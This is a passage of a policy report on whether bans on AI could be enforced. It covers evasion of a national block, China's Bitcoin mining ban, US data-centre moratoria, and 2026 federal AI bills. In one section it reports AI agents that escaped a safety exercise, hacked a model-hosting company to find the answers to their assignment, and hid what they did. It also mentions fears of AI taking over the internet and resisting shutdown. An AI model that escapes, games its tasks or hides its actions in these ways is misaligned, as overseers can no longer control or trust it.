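The simplest way past the block was a virtual private network (VPN), which sends a user's traffic through a server in another country so that the user appears to be there. Another way was Tor, a free network that hides a user's address by passing traffic through several volunteers' computers. Firewalls can recognise Tor's ordinary entry points, so some people use unlisted ones called bridges.

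Both studies report the same measurements of evasion. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other EU countries to estimate what Italy's figures would have been without the block. On April 3, the first working day of the block, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points above that estimate on a 0-to-100 index, and over the week they averaged about 21 points above it. The number of people using Tor bridges rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed.

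These figures show that people tried to get around the block, but not how many succeeded, because no daily data on VPN use were available. Searches declined over the next three days, perhaps because people had found a VPN that worked or had given up.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also point out that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on their computers, so evasion probably happened mostly at home. If so, a ban on a model would hold best at work, where use dependence matters most. A student can install a VPN in five minutes, but a bank that runs its customer service on a forbidden model leaves contracts, invoices and witnesses that could expose it.

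### How China stopped the miners

Bitcoin mining is how computers around the world maintain a shared record of transactions without a central bookkeeper. They compete to guess a number that lets them add the next batch of transactions, and the winner earns new bitcoins. The more guesses a miner makes per second, the more it earns, so miners fill warehouses with machines wherever electricity is cheap. The usual measure of mining power is the hashrate, the number of guesses per second. One exahash per second (EH/s) is a billion billion guesses a second.

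In May 2021 Vice Premier Liu He announced a crackdown on Bitcoin mining and trading, citing risks to China's financial markets. The campaign also served the country's climate goals. Fortune (2021) reported that large operators such as BTC.top and HashCow immediately said they would stop production in China.

Four provinces with plentiful energy held nearly 90% of China's mining, and their governments did most of the enforcement. *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026) describes their orders. Inner Mongolia published eight measures against mining on May 25, and Xinjiang ordered miners at industrial plants to shut down on June 9. On June 12, Yunnan's energy bureau said it would cut off miners' electricity, and on June 18, Sichuan told its power companies to do so immediately. A blanket national ban followed in September, according to Forkast (2022).

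Cutting the power was a good way to enforce the ban because electricity companies know which customers draw a heavy load day and night. It also cost the provinces little, because they found other buyers for the power. They sent 14% more electricity to other parts of China afterwards, helped by two new dams. Miners bore the losses, while people who owned bitcoins could still use them because the network kept running elsewhere. China did not depend on mining in any of the ways that might make a government hesitate to restrict AI. The case is therefore good evidence on whether a strong state can enforce a ban, but not on whether it would dare to impose one.

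### What happened to China's share

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a University of Cambridge research group, produced the standard estimates of where Bitcoin is mined. *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) showed that China's share was already falling before the ban. The series ends in January 2022, with the centre's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). The later figures below come from Hashrate Index, a data service run by Luxor, which sells equipment and services to miners. They appear in *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (South China Morning Post, 2025) and *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026).

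| Date | China's estimated share of world mining | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | Cambridge |
| April 2021, before the ban | 46% | Cambridge |
| July and August 2021 | 0% | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge |
| October 2025 | 14% | Hashrate Index |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% | Hashrate Index |

The fall to zero and the jump back to 22% a month later are hard to believe because of how Cambridge made its estimates. Most miners join a pool, which combines their computing power and divides the rewards. A few pools told Cambridge what share of their computing power came from internet addresses in each country, and Cambridge assumed that the rest of the world's mining was split between countries in the same way. Those pools accounted for only 32% to 38% of the world's mining power, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative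 Finance's *Methodology*.

A miner using a VPN appears to be wherever the VPN's server is. In August 2021, Ireland and Germany together seemed to host 9% of the world's mining, but *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) found little or no evidence of growing mining in either country. Cambridge doubts that anyone could have built hidden sites for a fifth of the world's mining within a month. It thinks many Chinese miners kept mining through the summer using foreign servers, then switched to Chinese ones once they felt safe enough. They had reason to switch because a distant server delays a miner's guesses, and a winning guess that arrives late earns nothing.

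The worldwide hashrate is a better guide to that summer because miners cannot disguise it with a VPN. It fell by 38% in June, less than China's 46% share in April, so most Chinese miners stopped, though some probably did not.

George and colleagues used electricity records as another check, comparing the four mining provinces with the rest of China before and after the ban. Monthly consumption fell by about 5% in the mining provinces, a reduction about as large as Portugal's entire electricity use. The exception was Sichuan, where consumption did not fall. Its many small dams may have supplied hidden miners with power outside the public grid, and its government had been slower to act.

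The recent estimates are less certain. Hashrate Index combines data from mining pools, sales of mining machines, and the spread of certain mining software, according to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026). Unlock Blockchain reports that CryptoQuant, another data company, has put China's share at 15% to 20%. Still, both companies find a large illegal industry years after the ban.

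Although China's share of world mining has fallen, the amount of mining there has grown. World mining has expanded about fivefold since January 2022, and China's part of it has risen from about 40 EH/s to 115. Before the ban it was probably no more than 90. Newer machines make more guesses with the same electricity, so China's miners may well use less power than before. But if the ban had been meant to cap total computation, as some AI proposals aim to do, it would have failed by now.

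### Where the machines went

Many of the machines left the country. Between April and August 2021, the United States' share of world mining rose from 16.8% to 35.4% and Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1%. These shares rose partly because the world total shrank when China dropped out, but the total had nearly recovered by the end of December. Kazakhstan then ran short of electricity, raised taxes on miners and began cracking down on unregistered ones.

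George and colleagues traced the move through customs records. China's exports of mining equipment to the United States rose, and the machines went mainly to states such as Texas and Georgia that already had a mining industry. Electricity use rose in those states, and old coal plants supplied the increase, which cancelled about a third of the electricity saved in China. The true leakage was probably larger, because the calculation covers Chinese provinces and American states but leaves out Kazakhstan and Russia.

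China had banned mining but kept making and exporting the machines. It was by far their largest manufacturer, so it could have limited mining worldwide by restricting their supply. It had little reason to, since it mainly wanted to end mining at home.

### Would a training run be easier to find?

A large mine and a large training run can look alike from outside. According to Cecere and Farahani's *Inside South America's Biggest Bitcoin Mining Facility*, the continent's biggest mining campus has a capacity of 240 megawatts. A frontier run on 100,000 chips, the upper end of Barnett's range, would need somewhat more than 100 megawatts, since each chip draws over a kilowatt including its share of servers and cooling. The sites are also becoming interchangeable. Philpot reports that listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and similar computing.

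A training run is easier to find than a Bitcoin mine, mainly because it is hard to split up. The owner of a 240-megawatt mine could divide it among a thousand sheds and earn nearly as much, because each machine guesses on its own. Chips that train a model must constantly exchange results, so developers pack them into one building or a few, joined by very fast connections. Sichuan's small dams could power many small, hidden mines, but none of those dams could have powered a frontier training run. Training runs would become harder to find if developers learned to train efficiently across many small sites, as Barnett fears.

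Tracking AI chips from the factory would help inspectors find them, although smugglers already get some past American export controls. A Bitcoin machine can do almost nothing except mine, so an inspector who finds a warehouse full of them has enough evidence of the offence. Inspectors who found AI chips would also have to check what the chips were doing, which is why proposals for a treaty include monitoring inside data centres.

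Owners of general-purpose chips can also switch them to other uses. In September 2022 Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, changed its design so that it no longer needed mining. Its miners had used graphics chips, and many switched to mining other currencies, which cancelled about 30% of the electricity saving, according to George and colleagues. After a ban on training, owners would probably switch to inference. That would be legal and would make the ban cost them much less, but they would still have the chips if they decided to break it.

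Moving abroad takes longer for AI than for mining. Mining machines need only cheap power and an internet connection, and the world's miners recovered from China's ban in about six months, less time than it takes to build a new AI data centre. However, a developer can rent chips in an existing data centre abroad and send the work there over the internet, without moving staff or equipment. How much training could escape a ban this way would depend on how many chips other countries had to spare.

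If AI training evaded a ban, there would be no public count of it, because a developer can train a model without telling anyone. Bitcoin's shared record shows roughly how much mining is going on, so anyone could see the world's hashrate drop in June 2021 and then recover. The growth of lawful computing also makes hiding easier. The South China Morning Post reports that illegal miners have taken advantage of a data-centre boom in energy-rich provinces, and a banned training run could go unnoticed in a data centre that openly serves customers.

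## American limits on building data centres, 2025 and 2026

China could close its Bitcoin mines because a mine cannot run without electricity. An AI data centre also needs land, water and permission to build. In the United States, city councils, county boards and state regulators grant much of that permission, and since 2025 hundreds of local governments and a few states have withheld it.

### Why construction became the target

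Data centres are more visible to the public than the training of AI models. A typical AI data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium*. Opponents complain of higher electricity bills, noise, heavy water use, lost farmland and pollution from the private gas plants that many developers build on site. Many are also angry with officials who offered tax breaks or signed non-disclosure agreements with technology companies, according to HPPR's *Data center backlash set to sway midterm elections* (2026).

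People who live near a proposed site can organise easily, as Mancur Olson's theory suggests, and they need to persuade only a few local officials who depend on their votes. But the AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* points out that a new data centre can raise bills for every customer in a utility's region. Those customers are harder to organise, though their monthly bills remind them of the grievance.

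Some opponents also fear AI itself, but most of the measures deal with power, water and land. A developer that solved those problems could therefore still train any AI model it wanted.

### Cities and counties

In August 2025 St. Charles, Missouri, became one of the first American cities to suspend data centre construction, initially for a year. Three Indiana counties also suspended projects that year, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). A year later the National League of Cities had found at least 76 local governments that had tried to stop or pause construction, most of them successfully. Only three, including St. Charles, had permanent bans. Most of the others had adopted moratoria, often to gain time for study, and Charlotte, North Carolina, chose one of 150 days (Farmington Voice's *Dozens of U.S. Cities Enact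 Data Center Moratoriums and Bans*).

These governments have only the powers that their states give them. Hood County, Texas, rejected a proposed moratorium after a state senator said the county had no authority to impose it and threatened legal action. Developers have also sued, and several places have withdrawn or replaced their moratoria in response, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*.

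### The states

By March 2026, legislators in at least 11 states had introduced moratorium bills, and several soon stalled. Maine's legislature passed one in April. It would have halted permits for data centres of 20 megawatts (MW) or more until November 2027, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026).

Governor Janet Mills of Maine vetoed a bill that would have imposed a statewide moratorium on building data centres. *Minority Leader Jeffries* (Barron, 2026) reports that Mills called a moratorium "appropriate" but objected that the bill made no exception for a project in the town of Jay. Jay had struggled since its mill closed. The prospect of one investment in one town was enough to defeat a restriction that the governor otherwise supported, much as Charles Lindblom's theory would predict.

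In June, New York's legislature passed a bill for a one-year moratorium on data centres above 20 MW, but Governor Kathy Hochul's office said it needed more work. On July 14 Hochul instead signed an executive order that made New York the first state with a moratorium. The order pauses state environmental permits for data centres of 50 MW or more until officials finish a study, which they expect to take about a year. It put little existing business at risk, because the largest data centres had not been going to New York, according to AP's *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026). But proposed data centres waiting to connect to the state's grid would need nearly 12,000 MW, according to MeriTalk's *New York pauses new hyperscale data centers for up to one year*.

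Oregon had more to lose, because Amazon alone has more than a dozen very large data centres there. In September Governor Tina Kotek stopped new data centre deals on state land, saying that state law gave her no power to impose a general moratorium (Jefferson Public Radio's *Gov. Kotek pauses data centers on state land* (2026)). A month later she told regulators to issue no air or water pollution permits for new or expanding data centres until July 2027. This had much the same effect as a general moratorium, because few large data centres can be built without those permits. An Amazon executive said Oregon could lose thousands of jobs and billions of dollars in investment as a result, according to KLCC's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026).

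Kotek was running for re-election against a Republican who attacked her past support for tax breaks. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, also told the state's environmental regulator not to issue permits for data centre projects. The law firm Bracewell expects that pause to end in mid-December, when the grid operator finishes a review. These governors could move quickly because they acted through permits and did not need their legislatures, but a governor can also resume permits without anyone's approval.

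### The federal bill

On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed a national moratorium. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) covers any data centre that develops or runs AI models "at scale", which it does not define. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack, the cabinet that holds servers. AI chips need this kind of equipment, so an owner could not avoid the moratorium by calling the building an ordinary data centre.

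The bill would stop work already under way as well as new projects. Finished data centres could keep running, so people would keep the models they already use. Owners could not upgrade them, but the bill does not say what counts as an upgrade. If replacing old chips with new ones counts, the country's AI computing power would stay roughly where it is; otherwise, it could still grow a good deal inside existing buildings.

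The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws meeting a long list of conditions. The laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release, prevent job losses and share the industry's gains. They would have to ensure that new data centres created union jobs and did not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. They would also have to let affected communities reject new data centres. Even then, the moratorium would end only if one of those laws expressly said so. A later Congress could repeal the act without meeting these conditions.

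To stop companies from building the same data centres abroad, the bill would ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. The ban would probably apply to nearly every country at present, including close allies.

Sanders introduced the bill alone. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced a House version with nine cosponsors on June 24 (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The House bill had 20 cosponsors by November, according to *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), an investor commentary hostile to the bill. Together with Ocasio-Cortez, they made up less than 5% of the House. After Democrats won both chambers in November, a group of sitting and incoming members renewed the call for a national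 moratorium, among them Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026).

A much weaker measure, the Ratepayer Protection Act, had far more support and passed the House 417 to 3 in September. It tells state regulators to consider making data centres above 100 MW pay for the grid upgrades they need. Senate Democrats then blocked it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Critics called the act symbolic because states could consider such rules and then reject them.

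### What voters decided in November 2026

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits or new requirements in 40, according to the National Law Review (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people with a data centre already in progress. Its voters rejected a proposal to require public hearings before the town approved large industrial projects (Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*). Other trackers counted between 44 and 47 measures nationwide.

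Some reports made the results sound more drastic than they were. The New Republic ran the headline *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026), but the article counts at least six places that specifically voted for bans. Many other measures were caps on size, and some were pauses as short as 180 days. The table shows the range. Its Ohio results come from WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), and its Kansas result comes from O'Shea Becker's *Citizen-led effort ends in landslide win for Ottawa hyperscale data center ban*.

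| Place | Measure | Legal force | Vote for limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubbard, Ohio | Ban on all data centres | Binding | 76% |
| Piqua, Ohio | Ban on data centres above 25 MW | Binding | 67% |
| Ottawa, Kansas | Ten-year moratorium on data centres above 25 MW | Binding | 72% |
| Grove City, Ohio | Citywide vote required on each large development | Binding | 55% |
| Monroeville, Ohio | Question on allowing data centres in the village | Advisory | 87% |

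In Ottawa, Kansas, residents collected enough signatures to put their proposal before the city commission, which took no action, so they sued. Under Kansas law, voters can force a decision on new legislation but not on the administration of existing policy. The city argued that the proposal only interfered with its zoning rules, but a judge disagreed because those rules did not mention data centres (O’Shea Becker, in *Ottawa residents win case against city*). The vote was therefore binding, and for ten years only the voters can change the result. The vote did not stop an active project, because the city had already ended its contract with the developer, which had failed to submit required agreements.

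Piqua's voters also removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved a data centre for Meta in November 2025 (WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*). Meta's project may well survive, since WVXU expects most Ohio projects with permits to go ahead. The recall could still have more effect than the ban, because officials elsewhere now know they can lose their jobs for approving a data centre.

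Seven of the Ohio measures set their limit at 25 MW, which roughly separates ordinary data centres from the largest ones. A site below that limit could run finished models for many customers but is too small for the largest training runs. The caps therefore restrict training more than inference, although their supporters were mostly concerned about electricity bills. The campaign group Conserve Ohio wants to put the same limit in the state constitution in 2027. It has roughly 150,000 signatures and will probably need more than 459,000, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026).

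### Campaign money and public opinion

Technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1, according to Data Center Resistance, a group quoted by Capital B. The group opposes data centres and has reason to present its side as the underdog, so the ratio may be exaggerated. If the industry did have a large spending advantage, it gained very little from it. That fits Pepper Culpepper's finding that business loses much of its power when an issue becomes prominent, since developers had done well while councils negotiated in private and did badly once the public was paying attention.

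Polls by organisations without an obvious stake also show broad opposition. In a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll in September, 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community and 11% supported one. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans were opposed (Trish, 2026, *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities*). In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress, but Trish, a political scientist, warns that exit polls have methodological limits.

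Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, an article by supporters of the federal bill, cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 85% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans opposed new data centres in their communities. People who oppose a data centre nearby may not want a moratorium, however. In Oregon, only 36% of voters favoured a moratorium, while nearly 75% opposed tax breaks for data centres, according to KLCC's *Gov. Tina Kotek says she now supports a data center moratorium* (2026).

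### Why approved projects usually survive

In many states, later rule changes don't apply to a developer who already holds a valid approval. Lawyers call this protection vested rights, and states differ on how far along a project must be to qualify. Without it, a company could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a lawful building and then lose the right to finish it. Some moratoria also exempt projects that are still waiting for approval. New York's applies only to applications that officials had not declared complete by July 14, according to PoliticsNY's *New York pauses permits for largest data centers* (2026).

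Voters can sometimes reject an approval before it becomes secure. In Wilmington, Ohio, they reversed the rezoning of more than 500 acres next to a proposed data centre campus. In Ashville, 82% of voters rejected the village's agreement with the developer EdgeConneX on two proposed buildings. Such a vote may harm a particular project more than a moratorium on future applications would.

Restrictions on new data centres could make those already running or fully approved more valuable, because customers would have to compete for space in them and the owners could charge higher rents. The National Law Review article reports early signs of this, though it is written for developers and investors and cites only market commentary. A company that mainly rents out finished data centres might welcome a moratorium that keeps competitors out, but one that needs ever more computing power for its own models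 would still be worse off.

### Projects delayed and moved

The research firm SemiAnalysis compared the restrictions with the records of thousands of projects. It found that more than 300 local moratoria and New York's order were likely to delay only three projects, totalling about 2.3 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). SemiAnalysis expects 38 GW of data centre capacity in 2027, more than double the 2026 figure, and its forecast had barely changed in a year.

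A moratorium delays a project only if it covers the site and takes effect while the developer still needs a permit it blocks. In Michigan, 45 moratoria affected almost no planned capacity. The moratorium in Brownsville, Texas, did not cover SpaceX's planned data centre because the city had removed the land from its limits. In Pennsylvania, by contrast, a township adopted its moratorium before the developer NorthPoint had applied for a permit, which pushed local approval into the next year. NorthPoint is still pursuing the project.

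SemiAnalysis's estimate leaves out the Texas permit pause, and its count of restrictions dates from September, before the November votes. In *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), the law firm McGuireWoods, which advises developers, cites $64 billion in blocked or delayed projects. That total is hard to compare with SemiAnalysis's estimate, which is in gigawatts, and some of the delayed projects may still go ahead.

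Some developers have moved their projects to other sites. After Kotek stopped a project on state land in Salem, its developers submitted plans for private land nearby. AI Now reports that another project met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line. President Donald Trump's administration also wants data centres on public land, partly to get around state and local opposition. Democrats in Congress have proposed bills to prevent this, according to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026).

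The votes may have more effect on projects not yet announced. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's lobby, says its members now question whether Ohio is still attractive (WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*). The coalition has an interest in making voters worry about lost investment. But Archie Hall of The Economist, who visited Michigan and Ohio, also thinks the restrictions could deter newer projects, and guesses that they will affect where companies build data centres more than whether they build them.

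### The arguments over moratoria

The coalition argues that data centres support banking, medicine and other services, and that a national moratorium would eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce credits data centres with 69,600 jobs in the state in 2025. That total includes construction jobs, many of which end when the building is finished. Supporters of moratoria reply that residents pay for the growth through higher bills and tax breaks. According to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*, some researchers think state tax incentives exceed the revenue data centres bring in.

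Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, objects that a national moratorium would help China take the lead in AI. The bill's export clause would partly address this by keeping American hardware out of rival data centres, but China could still use its own chips. The bill also quotes the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic in favour of slowing down. Both said they would support it if other countries did the same, whereas the bill would stop American construction whatever China did. Fetterman's objection is therefore strong against the federal bill, but much weaker against a town whose restrictions move a data centre to the next county.

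In *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, Nicol Turner Lee and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, argue that governments should hold companies accountable through oversight and that moratoria cannot replace it. Many supporters of moratoria would agree, and say they want a pause so that governments have time to write rules. But if officials write no new rules before a 180-day moratorium expires, it will have achieved only a delay.

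### Restraint or relocation?

So far these limits have mainly moved AI elsewhere or not affected it at all. They are easy to enforce, because nobody can hide the construction of a 100 MW building, but each covers a small area and most last a year or less. The delayed 2.3 GW is about 6% of the capacity forecast for 2027. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the slowest rate Peter Barnett cites, developers would make up for a 6% loss of computing power in about three weeks.

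The limits show that voters will restrict data centre construction despite the promise of jobs and tax revenue. Economic dependence on AI was not much of an obstacle, because a town that refuses a data centre keeps the AI services it already uses. Other places bear most of the economic cost, or gain the investment. A national moratorium would remove that advantage, which may be one reason so few members of Congress have sponsored it.

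Texas could provide a harder test because developers would struggle to replace its share of new capacity elsewhere in time. SemiAnalysis expects the state to supply nearly 30% of the American data centre capacity due in 2028. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who defeated Abbott in November, has called for an immediate moratorium, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

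## Bills and pledges to slow frontier AI in the United States

Limits on data centres leave developers free to train any model their existing machines can handle. In 2026 members of Congress also proposed to regulate training itself, and one bill would ban the most capable systems. None of these bills had become law by early December. Anthropic and OpenAI had each voluntarily held back or delayed models by then, but either company can reverse that decision at any time.

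### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced AI development temporarily. They cited an attack that OpenAI had disclosed in July, in which its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More than a thousand agents had escaped from a safety exercise to look for the answers to their assignment, and they tried to hide what they were doing, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

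*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

The bill sets a low threshold for superintelligence. Its definition starts at human-level AI, whereas the term generally means AI that surpasses human-level reasoning, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A law firm's briefing, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), lists further criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured computer systems, and keep running when a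 person tries to shut the system down. AI already speeds up research at Anthropic, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If meeting one criterion is enough, the ban could cover models that businesses use today.

Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, but its wording would determine whether people lost access to tools they already use.

The pause on advanced development would last until a new cabinet-level department was running and had issued safety rules. Developers would then have to submit a plan before building a model and obtain approval before releasing it. The department would monitor models throughout their life cycle and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction, or modify their own functions.

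Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

The pause has no fixed end date, so its length would depend heavily on the president. A president who disliked the law could appoint a secretary to approve weak rules within months. Kydland and Prescott's argument about flood defences implies that developers who expected this would keep ordering chips during the pause.

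Even some AI safety campaigners withheld their full support. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Casar said that others, including people in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

### Milder bills and the fight over state laws

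The main bipartisan bill on frontier models is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and introduced in the House in June. It would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". In June the Commerce Department had to stretch export law to cover Fable 5. The bill would give the department a power designed for the purpose, which would also cover models that a company used only internally. But because the risk must be "imminent", officials might be unable to stop a training run over fears about what the finished model could do a year later.

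Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to go further than this in some respects. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes five principles for legislation, including a limit on using AI models to build better AI models (recursive self-improvement). The table compares his proposals with the main bills and a bill that Representative Ro Khanna plans to introduce.

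| Proposal | Duties on developers | What the law would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Submit plans before development; obtain approval before release | Superintelligence permanently; advanced development until rules exist |
| FRONTIER Act | Report incidents; undergo independent audits; keep assessing safety | A model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the technical ability to shut systems down | Systems that cause certain catastrophic incidents |
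| Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act | Meet a set of federal safeguards | Models capable of recursive self-improvement, until the safeguards exist |
| Amodei's principles | Assess risks; undergo tests and audits; admit outside evaluators | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones for 60 to 90 days; models whose safety lags behind their capabilities |

Another dispute is over pre-emption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025, supporters tried to block state AI laws without passing federal rules to replace them, but failed. The White House then proposed a framework that would override state laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress has not enacted it.

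Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is taking a similar approach, rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws and require audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

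Federal pre-emption of state AI rules matters more since the November 2026 midterms, when Democrats won six more governorships, and they now hold 30. If Congress cannot pass a restriction, a few large states might. A federal law that replaced their rules with light ones would leave AI less restricted than if Congress had done nothing.

### Counting the votes in Congress

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. The new members take office in January 2027. The table shows how many Republican votes a restriction would need if every member voted and every Democrat supported it.

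| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Four Republican senators might vote for a mild bill. Josh Hawley of Missouri has already joined Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, on a bill that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the companies responsible. That bill would make companies pay for harm, but it wouldn't stop anyone from training a model. Democrats could also abolish the Senate's 60-vote rule with a simple majority, though the president could still veto a bill they passed.

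President Donald Trump would very probably veto a pause. In September he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that whoever wins the race to superintelligence "wins". An override would need about 18% of House Republicans and a quarter of Republican senators to vote against him. Obernolte and Nathaniel Moran of Texas, a chairman of the House's new AI safety caucus, would be obvious people to ask. But the caucus has a little over two dozen known members from both parties, and the FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors, so neither group could supply 31 Republicans, even for a bill much weaker than Sanders's.

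Congress overrode only one of Trump's ten first-term vetoes, his veto of the annual defence bill. Republicans find that bill hard to abandon, so attaching an AI restriction to it might work better than passing the restriction separately. Lawmakers are already trying this with chip export controls.

Democrats are not united on slowing AI. The House version of Sanders's data centre moratorium had only 20 cosponsors by November. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has not ruled out a special House committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one to protect their own authority. Unless Trump changes his mind or many Republicans break with him, a compulsory federal pause is very unlikely before his term ends in January 2029. A narrower law on audits and incident reports has a reasonable chance of passing.

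### What voters want, and what the industry spent

In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two, so voters worried about electricity bills and voters worried about human extinction could have given the same answer, and none of them had to say what Congress should do.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults about AI policy in autumn 2025 and found that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. That wording mentions no drawbacks, and few people will object to waiting until something is safe.

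Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology-policy organisation, surveyed about 3,100 adults in spring 2025. They found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. This is good evidence that Americans will accept slower progress in the abstract, but the question did not mention specific losses such as smaller pensions or cancelled projects. It also asked about rules, which are less drastic than a pause, and more drastic measures can be less popular. The data centre polls showed that far more Oregon voters opposed tax breaks than favoured a moratorium.

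The AI industry has funded both sides of the debate. Leading the Future, a political action committee launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million, backs candidates who favour light federal rules. Its funders include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

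Several candidates who wanted to restrict AI won. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, proposes to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, according to Crowell & Moring. William Lawrence, elected to the House from the same state, called for a pause on AI development. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, won a House seat in San Francisco. But Democrats did very well overall that year, so these victories don't show that a pause wins votes. The number of industry-backed candidates who won is also a poor measure of the industry's influence, since political committees often back people who were going to win anyway.

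### What the companies promised

In 2023 more than 1,000 scientists and industry leaders asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months, but no leading developer did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from models that weak. He had since changed his mind about the pace of development because AI was now helping to build its successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable version of the group that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

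Amodei proposed that companies take enough time to make each model safe, not that they stop training. Outside evaluators with the same access as employees would confirm that the companies had done so. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits to the pace of progress, and governments would seek an understanding with China. Competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, which is probably one reason he says some of this coordination would need government support. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the essay the same day, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too, according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026).

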